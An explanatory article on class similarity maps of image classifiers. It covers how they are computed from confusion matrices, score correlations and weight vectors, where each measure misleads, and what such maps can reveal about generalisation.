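# Class similarity maps of large image classifiers: how they are made, what they show and whether they reveal how models generalise

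## What a class similarity map is

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list of classes. When the list is long, some pairs of classes are much more similar than others. For example, a classifier with 1,000 classes will label one breed of dog as another fairly often, but will hardly ever label a dog as a bridge. A class similarity map is a picture of how similar every pair of classes is. Researchers use these maps to find mislabelled training images, to work out which visual cues a classifier depends on and, more ambitiously, to predict how it will behave on images unlike those it was trained on.

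### From pixels to probabilities

A map starts from numbers that the classifier computes anyway, so it helps to follow one image through. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, introduced a network called ResNet-50 that makes a convenient example. Its input is a square of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. Layer by layer, the network turns these into 2,048 small grids of 7 by 7 values, each grid recording roughly how strongly some learned pattern is present in each part of the image. It then averages every grid down to a single number. The resulting list of 2,048 numbers is the feature vector, $h$. (The 18- and 34-layer versions of the same network end with 512 numbers.)

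One layer remains. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, write it as a weight matrix $W$ with one row per class, plus a list $b$ of constants, also one per class. The row that belongs to class $j$ is its class weight vector, $w_j$, and it has the same length as $h$. The raw score of the class, its logit, is

$$z_j = w_j \cdot h + b_j$$

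The dot stands for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The classifier's answer is the class with the largest logit. A last formula, the softmax, converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$q_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Only the differences between logits matter here: adding the same amount to all of them leaves every probability where it was.

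The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives invented but realistic outputs for a photograph of a dog. Inverting the softmax shows how far each other class's logit lies below the logit for dog.

| Class | Probability | Logit gap to "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.9 | 0 |
| wolf | 0.06 | 2.7 |
| fox | 0.02 | 3.8 |
| cat | 0.0001 | 9.1 |
| turtle | 0.0000000001 | 22.9 |

Marking the answer right or wrong uses only the top row. A similarity map is built from the other rows, which show that wolf is close to the answer and turtle is far from it.

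The classifier learns that ordering as a side effect of learning to recognise all the classes with one shared set of features. Training adjusts $W$, $b$ and all the earlier layers to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which for a single image equals $-\log q_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. The loss does not depend on how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong classes, so for a picture of a dog, wolf and turtle are equally wrong. Yet the network in the textbook's example gives wolf 600 million times the probability of turtle.

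### Three families of model

ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, whose layers slide small learned filters across the image. Vision transformers mostly do without these filters. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut the image into square patches, typically 16 pixels wide, and process the sequence of patches the way a language model processes a sequence of words. They add an item called the class token to the sequence and use its final state as the feature vector, which has between 768 and 1,280 numbers, depending on the size of the model. When the model is adapted to a particular list of classes, a single linear layer again turns this vector into logits, so the notation above still applies.

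Image-text models have no fixed list of classes. The best known is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). CLIP has one network that turns images into vectors and another that does the same for text. Training moves the two vectors of a matching pair closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart. To use CLIP as a classifier, one puts each class name into a sentence such as "A photo of a dog" and feeds the sentence to the text network, whose output vector replaces $w_j$. CLIP scales all vectors to length one and drops the constants $b_j$. The best version reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, the standard test, without training on any of its 1.28 million labelled images.

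Similarity between classes in CLIP therefore depends partly on wording. Radford and colleagues point out that ImageNet has two classes called "crane", the bird and the construction machine. Given only the name, the text network produces the same weight vector for both, so a map built from those vectors would show the two classes as identical.

### ImageNet-1k and WordNet

Much of the research on class similarity uses ImageNet-1k, the 1,000-class image set used in an annual competition that began in 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers built it. The version in use since 2012 has 1,281,167 training images, with 732 to 1,300 per class, and 50,000 validation images, with 50 per class. It is still a standard dataset, used for example in *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026).

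The class names come from WordNet, a dictionary database that psychologists at Princeton began in 1985 to study how people store word meanings. WordNet groups synonyms into single entries and arranges the noun entries from general to specific: a dog is a canine, a canine is a carnivore, a carnivore is a mammal, and so on up to "entity". The organisers chose the 1,000 classes so that none is an ancestor of another, so "dog" cannot be a class if "whippet" is one. Each class has a place in this tree, which people built without image classifiers in mind, and researchers can compare a similarity map with it.

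The choice of classes also affects how any ImageNet map looks. For the first competition, the organisers picked categories at random and then removed the obscure ones by hand. In 2012 they replaced 90 classes with dog breeds to test finer distinctions. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, counts 118 dog breeds among the 1,000 classes (Russakovsky and colleagues give 120) and only three classes of person: groom, baseball player and scuba diver. A large, dense cluster of dogs on a map is therefore due in large part to the organisers' choice of classes, and its size is not evidence that dogs are especially important to the networks.

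### Two separate choices

A classifier with 1,000 classes has 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs of classes. Making a map requires choosing a measure that gives a number for each pair, and then a way to draw all those numbers so that a person can understand them.

One can measure similarity at any stage of the pipeline, by comparing two classes' weight vectors, their class means (the average feature vector over all images of a class) or the scores they receive on the same images, or by counting how often the classifier mistakes one class for the other. The results go into a class similarity matrix, a table with one row and one column per class. The drawing can be this table, with colours in place of numbers and rows sorted to bring similar classes together, or it can be a tree, a graph with lines between similar classes, or a scatter plot. The scatter plot is made by projection, which places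 points from a space of many dimensions on a flat page.

A class similarity map is misleading if it uses a bad measure of similarity, however well it is drawn. *Visualizing Classification Structure of Large-Scale Classifiers* (Alsallakh, Yan and colleagues, 2020) points out that if similarity is measured by counting mistakes, a classifier that makes no errors appears to have no similar classes, even if its scores for wrong classes are full of structure. Imperfect classifiers have a milder form of this problem. ImageNet-1k has 999,000 possible mistakes, one cell for each pairing of a true class with a different predicted class, but only 50,000 validation images. About 95% of the cells would therefore stay empty even if the classifier got every image wrong. An empty cell may mean that two classes have little in common, or that there were too few images to catch the confusion.

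A similarity map can mislead even when the values in the matrix are correct. In the same paper, Alsallakh and colleagues computed a similarity matrix for a network that recognises 2,622 celebrities. In this matrix, people who usually wear glasses were highly similar to one another. But the researchers sorted it with an algorithm that builds nested groups, and the broadest division was between men and women. The glasses wearers were therefore scattered across the picture and did not form a visible block of colour. A second algorithm, which lets groups overlap, recovered them. Even when sorting does not hide a group, several orderings of the same matrix can be equally plausible and can suggest different groups to the eye.

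### Where the idea came from

Class similarity maps build on an observation that predates current networks, which is that classifiers tend to confuse categories with related meanings. In *What does classifying more than 10,000 image categories tell us?*, Deng, Berg and colleagues (2010) trained support vector machines, an earlier type of classifier, on hand-designed image features and tabulated their mistakes over 7,404 ImageNet categories. When they listed the categories in WordNet order, the mistakes fell roughly into square blocks along the diagonal of the table, with animals and artefacts as the two largest, because the classifiers tended to confuse categories that are close together in WordNet. The researchers called the match "by no means exact" and noted that WordNet is an imperfect measure of similarity, partly because it places tuna the food and tuna the fish on distant branches.

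In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean focused on a classifier's scores rather than its mistakes. They argued that a small network trained to imitate a large one should copy all of the large network's probabilities, including those of the wrong classes. A picture of a BMW, they wrote, has a very small chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck but a far smaller chance of being mistaken for a carrot, and such ratios "tell us a lot about how the cumbersome model tends to generalize". *Bayesian Dark Knowledge* (2015) credits Hinton and colleagues with coining the term "dark knowledge" for this hidden information.

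In one of their experiments, they trained a small network to match a large network's probabilities on handwritten digits, but removed every 3 from the training images. The small network's only information about 3s was the probability of a 3 that the large network gave to each image of another digit, such as a 2, 5 or 8. After the researchers corrected a single constant in the logit for 3, the small network recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. Wrong-class scores evidently carry usable information about a class. The setting was easy, though, with ten classes and test digits of the same kind as the training digits.

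The paper also contains something close to a class similarity matrix. Hinton and colleagues wanted to know which labels tended to be predicted together by their network for an internal Google collection of 100 million images with 15,000 labels. They computed the covariance of the network's predictions, which measures how far two classes' scores rise and fall together, and used it to cluster the classes. One cluster held bridge, cable-stayed bridge, suspension bridge, viaduct and chimney. They used the clusters to divide work among specialist networks and did not study them further in the paper.

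*Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues, 2017) made the structure itself the subject. It introduced Blocks, an interactive tool that shows a table of a network's mistakes beside a tree of the classes and lets the user click through to the images. It too found blocks that followed WordNet, in convolutional networks trained without using the tree. The 2020 paper with the celebrity faces then replaced counts of mistakes with correlations between classes' scores, and applied the method to scenes and sounds as well as faces. This measure is closely related mathematically to the 2015 covariance, rescaled so that common and rare classes count equally, although the paper presents it as new. The paper's main contribution was to draw the matrix and study it.

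### What "reveals how the model generalises" can mean

How a model generalises is how it handles images that were not in its training set. The claim that a class similarity map reveals this can mean any of three things, and the kind of evidence differs for each.

The most modest claim is that classes close together on the map are the ones the classifier will confuse on new images similar to its training images. ImageNet's validation images are of this kind, because its organisers gathered them by the same search procedure as the training images. Hinton's remark about the BMW is a claim of this type. Researchers can check such a claim by counting the classifier's mistakes on images held back from training. If the map was itself made by counting mistakes, the check needs a different set of images, because otherwise it only compares the map with itself.

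A claim about cues goes further, because it is about why two classes are similar. Two celebrities may receive similar scores because their faces are alike or because both wear glasses, and the similarity number is the same either way. Glasses are an incidental cue, which means they accompany a class in the training images without defining it. Backgrounds are another common example. A map can give reason to suspect that a classifier relies on such a cue, but confirming it requires an intervention, such as finding or making images without the cue and checking whether the scores change.

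The boldest claim is that class similarity, measured on images like those in the training set, predicts how a classifier will behave under distribution shift. Distribution shift is any difference between the images a model was trained on and those it is later given. For example, a classifier trained on photographs may be given drawings, or familiar objects in unusual places.

Researchers test this in two easily confused ways. *LCA-on-the-Line* (2024) compares many models, measuring how far each one's wrong answers on ImageNet lie from the right ones in the WordNet tree and relating that distance to the model's accuracy on shifted test sets. *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) looks within each model. It uses the weight vectors of ten classifiers to rank classes by distance, pastes objects onto backgrounds taken from images of nearer and more distant classes, and tracks how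 accuracy changes as the distance grows. Comparing models could help someone choose one without showing which images that model will get wrong.

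## Measuring similarity from mistakes and scores

The most direct evidence that a classifier treats two classes as similar is that it mistakes one for the other. A confusion matrix counts these mistakes. Cell $C_{ij}$ is the number of test images of class $i$ that the classifier labelled $j$, so correct answers lie on the diagonal and mistakes lie off it.

Turning the counts into a similarity measure takes two steps. Dividing each row by its total gives the rate at which class $i$ receives the label $j$, and averaging the two directions gives one number per pair:

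$$M_{ij} = \frac{C_{ij}}{\sum_k C_{ik}}, \qquad s_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(M_{ij} + M_{ji})$$

Suppose there are 50 test images each of leopards and jaguars, and the classifier labels 10 leopards as jaguars and 4 jaguars as leopards. The two rates are 0.20 and 0.08, and the similarity is their average, 0.14. *Deep Multimodal Wearable Sensor Fusion for Detection of Body-Focused Repetitive Behaviors* (2026) calculates the similarity between gestures in the same way, then uses $1 - s_{ij}$ as a distance to build a tree of the classes.

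Averaging the two directions loses information. *The Confusion is Real* (Fröhlich, Heinlein and colleagues, 2026) keeps them separate by treating the confusion matrix as a graph with arrows between classes. In a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, the graph for an intermediate layer had a strong arrow from "flatfish" to "man" but none in return. The cause was that many flatfish photographs show an angler holding up the catch. Averaging would have halved the arrow's weight and hidden that the problem lay in the flatfish pictures.

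### Two blocks with nearly all the errors

The best-known result from confusion matrices comes from the 2017 paper that introduced Blocks. Alsallakh and colleagues tabulated the mistakes that publicly available convolutional networks made on the ImageNet validation images, then reordered the rows and columns to put similar classes side by side. Two large blocks along the diagonal held more than 98% of the mistakes. One block contained natural things such as plants and animals, and the other contained artefacts such as vehicles and devices. Smaller blocks within each one again held most of its mistakes.

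Two blocks this large would catch many errors by chance. If they hold about 400 and 600 classes, and mistakes fall at random, the share that stays inside a block is

$$0.4^2 + 0.6^2 = 0.52$$

The exact block sizes hardly matter, since the share of random mistakes that stay within a block can't fall much below one half for any division into two blocks. The share that cross between blocks is more informative. If mistakes were random, 48% would cross, but fewer than 2% of the networks' mistakes did, so crossings were at least 24 times rarer than expected by chance.

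The researchers chose the order of the rows from the mistakes themselves, and a sorting algorithm will gather some errors into blocks even when the errors are random. But the blocks follow the WordNet hierarchy, which was made independently of the networks. Fröhlich and colleagues also found that natural and man-made classes separate clearly in the mistakes of their CIFAR-100 network, although they attribute part of the effect to the unequal sizes of the two groups.

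So the division is real but very coarse. It shows that a network rarely mistakes a bird for a lorry, but not which birds the network treats as similar. Finding that out requires enough mistakes to fill in the cells within each block.

### Why the measure fades as classifiers improve

AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012, was one of the classifiers in the Blocks study. It misclassified 42.6% of the validation images, or 21,300. A classifier with 90% accuracy misclassifies only 5,000, which leaves at least 99.5% of the 999,000 off-diagonal cells in the confusion matrix empty.

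At 90% accuracy, a classifier makes on average five mistakes on the 50 validation images of a class, spread over 999 possible wrong labels. If it mistakes class A for class B 1% of the time, the chance that it makes this mistake on none of the 50 images of A is $0.99^{50}$, or about 61%. The cell for this pair is therefore usually zero, just as it is for a pair the classifier never confuses. Only confusions with a rate of several percent show up reliably.

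Some of the difficulty comes from how the matrix is displayed. Görtler, Wongsuphasawat and colleagues, who surveyed 20 machine learning practitioners at Apple for *NEO* (2022), point out that improving a model moves counts onto the diagonal, where they make the remaining confusions harder to see. Their tool can leave the diagonal out of the colour scale, as Blocks does. Blocks can also use a logarithmic scale, because a few pairs have very large counts and most non-zero cells have small ones. These changes make the existing mistakes easier to see but do not add to their number.

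Two experiments show that a classifier's mistakes reveal less about class similarity as they become rarer. In *Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks*, Filus and Żarski (2025) trained six networks on a reduced version of ImageNet and compared each network's confusion matrix with the similarities between its class weight vectors. The agreement peaked after about 25 of the 400 passes through the training images, then declined, which they attribute to the falling number of mistakes. Fröhlich and colleagues used a vision transformer that reached almost 100% accuracy on its training images, and they call the resulting graph "barely interpretable". Its modularity, the usual score for how cleanly a graph divides into groups, nevertheless rose, because almost no arrows were left to connect one group with another. A high modularity score is therefore poor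 evidence of class structure when a classifier makes few mistakes.

They get around the problem by looking at earlier layers. They train a simple linear classifier on the numbers that an intermediate layer computes, using the full network's predictions as labels, and tabulate its mistakes on images it has not seen. This classifier is weaker than the full network and makes more errors, so there is more to map. The link between flatfish and man was easy to see at the second of the ResNet-50's four stages and faint at the last. However, the map then describes an intermediate stage, and later layers may remove some of the similarity before the network gives its answer.

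Label errors also matter more as classifiers make fewer mistakes. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the ImageNet validation set and found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect. A classifier with 90% accuracy disagrees with only 10% of the original labels, so some of its counted mistakes are likely to be correct answers to mislabelled images. But the new labels also turn some apparently correct answers into mistakes, and they raise the accuracy of conventionally trained classifiers by at most 1.2%.

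### Uneven classes and pictures with several labels

Many image collections, unlike ImageNet's validation set, have more images of some classes than others, so raw confusion counts mostly reflect which classes are common. If a class has 10,000 test images and the classifier confuses 2% of them with a neighbour, that cell of the confusion matrix holds 200. A class with 50 images and a confusion rate of 20% adds only 10, although the similarity is ten times as strong. In their 2020 paper, Alsallakh and colleagues note that common classes then largely determine how an algorithm orders the matrix, even when most classes are rare.

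Dividing each row by its total makes the rates comparable across classes, but not equally reliable. If a class has five test images, each measured rate must be a multiple of 20%, so a single odd photograph can make two classes look similar.

Pictures with more than one correct label are a deeper problem, because a confusion matrix records each mistake as a link between one true class and one predicted class. Suppose a picture shows a mouse, a keyboard and a desk, and the classifier predicts a mouse, a desk and a monitor. It has missed the keyboard and added a monitor, but the output doesn't show whether it mistook one for the other, so the error has no obvious cell in the matrix.

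ImageNet nominally avoids this by giving every image a single label, but Volkov and colleagues found that 33.3% of the validation images should have several labels and another 3.8% show none of the 1,000 classes. One image labelled "computer mouse" also shows a keyboard, a desk, a mobile phone and a T-shirt. A classifier that answers "computer keyboard" is correct, but the confusion matrix counts this as mistaking a mouse for a keyboard.

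For problems with several kinds of label, Görtler and colleagues keep the confusion matrix and let the user sum or filter its cells. If a classifier must name both a fruit (three options) and its taste (three options), there are nine possible combinations, so the full matrix has 81 cells, compared with 9 for fruit alone. The user can add up the cells over all tastes to see the confusions between fruits, or look only at the apples to see the confusions between tastes. This works when each picture has exactly one label of each kind, but it does not settle how to handle an unordered set of labels such as mouse, keyboard and desk.

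### Counting the runners-up

A classifier computes a score for every class on every image, and a confusion matrix uses only the highest. *Confusion Graph* (Jin, Dou and colleagues, 2017) uses the top five. It rescales each image's top five scores to sum to one, then adds each wrong class's share to the link between that class and the true one.

For example, suppose a classifier gives a picture of a cat scores of 0.5 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for deer, and we keep these three. Rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125. The link between cat and dog grows by 0.25 and the link between cat and deer by 0.125, even though the classifier was right. With five scores per image, 50,000 validation images make at least 200,000 additions to the graph, while a confusion matrix for a classifier with 90% accuracy would record 5,000 mistakes.

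The method still needs a correct label for each image, and the links have no direction. Jin and colleagues also delete the weaker links before they look for groups, removing the weakest 95% for CIFAR-100. Fröhlich and colleagues observe that the older graph therefore lacks the link between flatfish and man, which is systematic but weak at the network's final layer.

### Correlating the scores

The measure in the 2020 paper by Alsallakh and colleagues uses all the scores and dispenses with the labels. Let $P_j$ be the score of class $j$, regarded as a quantity that varies from image to image, and let $E$ stand for the average over all images. The similarity of classes $j$ and $k$ is the Pearson correlation of their scores:

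$$\rho_{jk} = \frac{E(P_j P_k) - E(P_j)\,E(P_k)}{\sqrt{E(P_j^2) - E(P_j)^2}\;\sqrt{E(P_k^2) - E(P_k)^2}}$$

The numerator is positive if the two scores tend to be above their own averages on the same images, and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. The denominator measures how much each score varies, and dividing by it keeps the result between −1 and 1.

An invented example with three classes and four photographs shows how it works. The numbers are logits.

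| Photograph | dog | wolf | truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| a dog | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| a wolf | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| a truck | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| another truck | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| Average | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The classifier gets all four right, so its confusion matrix has nothing off the diagonal and would make dog as different from wolf as from truck. For the correlation of dog and wolf, the average product of the two scores is (48 + 35 + 2 + 2) / 4 = 21.75. Subtracting the product of the averages, 16, leaves 5.75. The variances are 7.5 for dog and 6.5 for wolf, so

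$$\rho_{\text{dog, wolf}} = \frac{5.75}{\sqrt{7.5 \times 6.5}} \approx 0.82$$

The same calculation gives −0.93 for dog and truck and −0.97 for wolf and truck. The correlations therefore group dog with wolf and separate both from truck, even though the classifier made no mistakes.

The formula does not use true labels, so the photographs above could have been unlabelled and the result would be the same. It does not need errors either, because even a photograph of a truck carries information about dog and wolf when the classifier gives both a low score. Every image contributes to every pair of classes, whereas in a confusion matrix it adds one count to one cell. Images with several labels do not complicate the calculation, because it does not match predictions with true classes.

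This makes the method practical for classifiers with very many classes. Alsallakh and colleagues applied it to a classifier for 3,755 handwritten Chinese characters, with 60 test samples of each. A confusion matrix for this test would have 14 million cells and at most 225,300 mistakes to fill them. The correlations grouped characters that share a stroke, such as a horizontal line across the top.

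### Probabilities, logits or ranks

The formula works with any kind of score, but the choice of score makes a large difference. The logits in the table above give a correlation of 0.82 between dog and wolf, but converting them to probabilities with the softmax changes the correlation to −0.08.

Part of the reason is that probabilities must sum to one, so when a model gives more probability to "dog" on a dog photograph, less is left for "wolf". Having only three classes exaggerates this competition. The other part of the reason, which remains with hundreds of classes, is that a few images dominate the correlation. With $m$ classes the average probability is $1/m$, but a given class gets a probability near zero on most images and near one on a few. The two truck photographs give dog and wolf probabilities of 0.002 or less, and differences that small barely affect the correlation, even when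 they separate an implausible class from an absurd one.

Alsallakh and colleagues saw the effect in real data. Similarities computed from probabilities were strongly skewed, with most pairs at the low end and a long tail of high values. A map drawn from them could show small, tight clusters but hid the broad divisions.

They tried two remedies. The first was to compute the similarities from logits, which have a less skewed distribution, and this made the similarities less skewed too. The second was to replace each score by its rank, from 1 to $m$, and correlate the ranks, a variant they call Spearman's coefficient. The resulting similarities had a nearly normal distribution. Ranks discard the size of the gaps between scores, so they give a rougher picture than logits. The researchers recommend looking at both.

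A weakness of logits is that adding the same amount to all of an image's logits changes the correlations between classes but not the image's probabilities. For example, adding 10 to all three logits of the dog photograph and of the first truck photograph leaves the classifier's output unchanged, but the correlation between dog and truck goes from −0.93 to 0.46 because all the scores now rise and fall together. The cross-entropy loss does not penalise such shifts. One can check for them by averaging each image's logits, and remove them by subtracting that average. Ranking the classes within each image also avoids the problem, since a common shift does not alter their order.

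### Indoor and outdoor scenes

The main demonstration used Places365, a collection of photographs in 365 scene classes. Alsallakh and colleagues ran a ready-made AlexNet on its 36,500 validation images, correlated the logits for all 66,430 pairs of classes, and sorted the resulting matrix with a clustering algorithm. The sorted matrix showed two large blocks, one of rooms and one of outdoor scenes.

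The people who assembled Places365 had made the same division, choosing its classes from a taxonomy that separates indoor from outdoor scenes and divides the outdoor ones into natural and man-made. The smaller blocks that the algorithm found also largely matched those that appeared when the researchers ordered the matrix by the taxonomy. A public notebook, listed in Ecosyste.ms' *blocks*, applies the method to the same scenes with a newer network, ResNet-18. According to the paper, the notebook also shows that the confusion matrix does not reveal the coarse groups.

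This difference is unsurprising given the amount of data. A confusion matrix for Places365 has 132,860 off-diagonal cells and at most 36,500 mistakes to fill them. A correlation between two unrelated classes, measured over 36,500 independent images, has a typical sampling error of about 0.005, so even a weak positive or negative relationship stands out from noise. Broad divisions consist of many weak relationships, which are lost when counts are sparse.

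The advantage also held for audio. AudioSet contains about two million sound clips, often with several of the 527 possible labels per clip. "Music" and "Speech" each apply to nearly half of the clips. When the researchers tabulated which labels occur together, these two classes formed bright lines across the whole table and obscured most other structure. Correlating a classifier's logits instead produced coherent groups. Two of the largest centred on "Inside" and "Outside", which the official taxonomy treats as minor categories. Alsallakh and colleagues take this as a sign that the acoustics of the surroundings strongly influence the classifier's predictions.

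### What the correlation depends on

The correlation between two classes' scores depends on the set of images as well as the classifier. In the example above, dog and wolf had a correlation of 0.82 over four photographs, mainly because both scored high on animals and low on trucks. On the two animal photographs alone, the dog score falls from 8 to 5 while the wolf score rises from 6 to 7, so the correlation is −1. Two images always give 1 or −1, but the sign can also reverse in large sets. The correlation mostly reflects what separates canines from everything else when the images are varied, and what separates dogs from wolves when they all show canines.

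This limits the 2020 paper's claim that the measure handles imbalance between classes. Dividing by each score's own variation does prevent a common class from looking similar to everything just because it is common. But the averages still run over all the images in the set, so the most common kinds of image have the most influence on every cell. About one in eight ImageNet validation images shows a dog, and these images affect even the measured similarity of teapots and vases. Reweighting the images, or computing the matrix on several subsets, would show how much a given block depends on the mix of images.

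A high correlation also does not mean that the classifier confuses the two classes. The formula subtracts each class's average logit, so if one class's logit is always exactly 20 below another's, the two are perfectly correlated even though the classifier would never choose the lower one. Predicting mistakes requires the gap between the scores as well as the correlation.

The most serious ambiguity is that two classes can both score high on the same images because they look alike or because the images contain both. Jin and colleagues found a group of CIFAR-100 classes made up of bed, table, chair, television, couch, wardrobe and keyboard. They attribute it to these objects appearing together in pictures of living rooms and bedrooms, since a bed and a television don't look much alike. Their measure uses labels and runner-up scores of the same kind that correlations use, so correlations have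 the same problem. A third of ImageNet's validation images deserve several labels, so the problem is probably not rare.

Volkov and colleagues' new annotations make it possible to separate the two explanations. The team drew boxes around the objects in each image and tested classifiers on crops containing exactly one annotated object. If the scores for mouse and keyboard rise together on full photographs but not on these crops, the cause is that the photographs show both objects. If a keyboard on its own still raises the score for mouse, the classifier itself associates the two objects, which it may have learned from training pictures that show them side by side.

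### What recent work uses

Researchers still measure similarity by counting mistakes when a model makes many of them. In *The Value of Being Wrong*, Zhao and Yu (2026) studied vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in text. These models are often poor at fine distinctions, and one misclassified 4,881 of 5,994 bird photographs. Its mistakes were highly repetitive. In fine-grained classification, the 100 most frequent pairs of true and predicted class from one set of images accounted for 45.5% of the mistakes on a separate validation set, and 94.2% of the validation mistakes repeated a pair that had occurred in the first set. When a model makes this many mistakes, they fill much of its confusion matrix, which can then be used to predict new mistakes of the same kind.

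This regularity did not hold for open-ended questions. Only 3.0% of the wrong answers exactly repeated an earlier pair, partly because the same answer can be worded in many ways, such as "park" and "public garden". Zhao and Yu therefore used vectors from a text model to compare the meanings of wrong and right answers, and found that the wrong answers were closer in meaning to the right ones than randomly chosen answers were. *CAPT* (2026) also starts from recurring confusions, here those of models like CLIP. It stores them in a "Confusion Bank", uses them to adapt the model, and reports resolving 50.72% of confusable sample pairs.

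Tools for inspecting classifiers differ in whether and how they use the confusion matrix. Fröhlich and colleagues apply it to intermediate layers, as described above. Filus and Żarski use it alongside a measure based on weights to check whether a network's mistakes match its internal similarities. For images with several labels, *MLMC* (2025) offers an interactive evaluation without confusion matrices.

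Other recent work measures similarity from inside the model. *Enhancing Conformal Prediction via Class Similarity* (2025) concerns classifiers that return a set of possible labels with a guarantee on how often the set includes the right one. It uses a similarity matrix built from the model's learned features to discourage sets of unrelated labels. Bersch and colleagues study ten ImageNet classifiers that are accurate enough to leave most of a confusion matrix empty. They instead calculate class distances from the last layer's weights, which requires no test images.

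## Measuring similarity from weights and internal features

Correlating scores requires a set of images, and the result depends on the images chosen. Comparing the class weight vectors avoids this because it requires only the model file.

### The angle between two classes

The usual comparison is the cosine of the angle between two class weight vectors:

$$\cos(w_i, w_j) = \frac{w_i \cdot w_j}{\lVert w_i\rVert\,\lVert w_j\rVert}$$

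The double bars stand for the length of a vector. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. A feature raises the cosine if it counts for both classes or against both, and lowers it if it counts for one and against the other. Bersch and colleagues treat each row of the last layer as a prototype of its class and use one minus this cosine as the distance between classes.

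Cosine similarity discards the lengths of the weight vectors. *Semantics at an Angle* (You, 2025) identifies this as a weakness wherever length carries meaning. Length matters in a classifier. For example, two classes with weight vectors (1, 0) and (3, 0) and equal constants have a cosine of 1, but the classifier still separates them, because the second class scores higher than the first when the first feature is positive and lower when it is negative.

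The other common measure compares class means, the average feature vectors $\mu_i$ over the images of each class. It needs labelled images, and it usually starts by subtracting the average $\mu$ over all classes:

$$\cos(\mu_i - \mu,\; \mu_j - \mu)$$

The subtraction matters because ResNet-50 replaces negative values with zero (a step called ReLU) just before it averages its grids. No entry of a feature vector is therefore below zero, so the cosine between two raw class means cannot be negative, and whatever all the images have in common pushes it towards 1.

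A class mean is the average position of a class's images in feature space. The last layer uses each class's weight vector to compute that class's score from an image's features. Class means and weight vectors tend to align late in training, as part of neural collapse. Before then, they can give different similarity maps.

### From weights to score correlations

A short derivation connects weight cosines to the correlations of the previous section. Let $\bar h$ be the average feature vector over some set of images. On any one image, the logit of class $i$ differs from its own average by $w_i \cdot (h - \bar h)$, because the constant $b_i$ cancels. Multiplying this by the same quantity for class $j$ and averaging over the images gives the covariance of the two logits:

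$$\mathrm{Cov}(z_i, z_j) = w_i^{\top} \Sigma\, w_j$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features. Its diagonal holds the variance of each feature, and the other cells show how pairs of features rise and fall together. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{w_i^{\top}\Sigma\, w_j}{\sqrt{w_i^{\top}\Sigma\, w_i}\,\sqrt{w_j^{\top}\Sigma\, w_j}}$$

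The correlation has the same form as the cosine, but with $\Sigma$ inserted in every product. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, $\Sigma$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, so the common factor cancels and the correlation equals the cosine. With any other $\Sigma$, the two measures differ for at least some weight vectors.

They can disagree a lot. Consider a classifier with two features and three classes, whose weight vectors are (2, 1), (2, −1) and (−4, 0). The cosine of the first two is (4 − 1) / 5 = 0.6. Suppose the features are uncorrelated, with variance 1 for the first and 4 for the second. The covariance of the first two logits is then

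$$2 \times 2 \times 1 + 1 \times (-1) \times 4 = 0$$

and so is their correlation. If the variances are the other way round, 4 and 1, the correlation is 15/17, or 0.88. The weights, and therefore the cosine, are the same in both cases.

The cosine is computed from the weights alone, without images, so it treats every feature as if it varied equally. A feature that hardly changes from image to image has little effect on how the scores vary, even if its weights are large, but those weights still count fully in the cosine.

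### A shift that changes no prediction

Adding the vector (6, 0) to all three weight vectors gives (8, 1), (8, −1) and (2, 0). This raises every logit by six times the image's first feature. The increase is the same for all classes on a given image, so the similarities between the weight vectors change but the class probabilities stay the same.

| | Original weights | After adding (6, 0) |
|---|---|---|
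| Cosine, classes 1 and 2 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| Cosine, classes 1 and 3 | −0.89 | 0.99 |
| Logit correlation, classes 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Logit correlation, classes 1 and 3 | −0.71 | 0.97 |
| Sum of squared weights | 26 | 134 |

The correlations use feature variances of 1 and 4. The weight vectors for classes 1 and 3 used to point in nearly opposite directions, but they now look closer than those for classes 1 and 2. A map of the new weights would put the wrong pair together, even though the two classifiers give identical answers on every possible image.

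The remedy is to subtract the mean weight vector from each class's weights before taking cosines. The mean of the shifted vectors is (6, 0), so subtracting it restores the original values. The equivalent for correlations is to subtract each image's mean logit, as the previous section suggested. Apart from the constants, the two subtractions are the same operation, because an image's mean logit is the dot product of the mean weight vector and the image's features.

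Ordinary training already does much of this work. Weight decay, a standard part of training, penalises the sum of the squared weights. If $m$ is the number of classes and $v$ a vector added to all of them, the penalty becomes

$$\sum_j \lVert w_j + v\rVert^2 = \sum_j \lVert w_j\rVert^2 + 2\,v\cdot\sum_j w_j + m\,\lVert v\rVert^2$$

which is smallest when $v$ is minus the mean weight vector. Weight decay therefore favours weights that average to zero, like the original ones in the example, where the penalty is 26 instead of 134.

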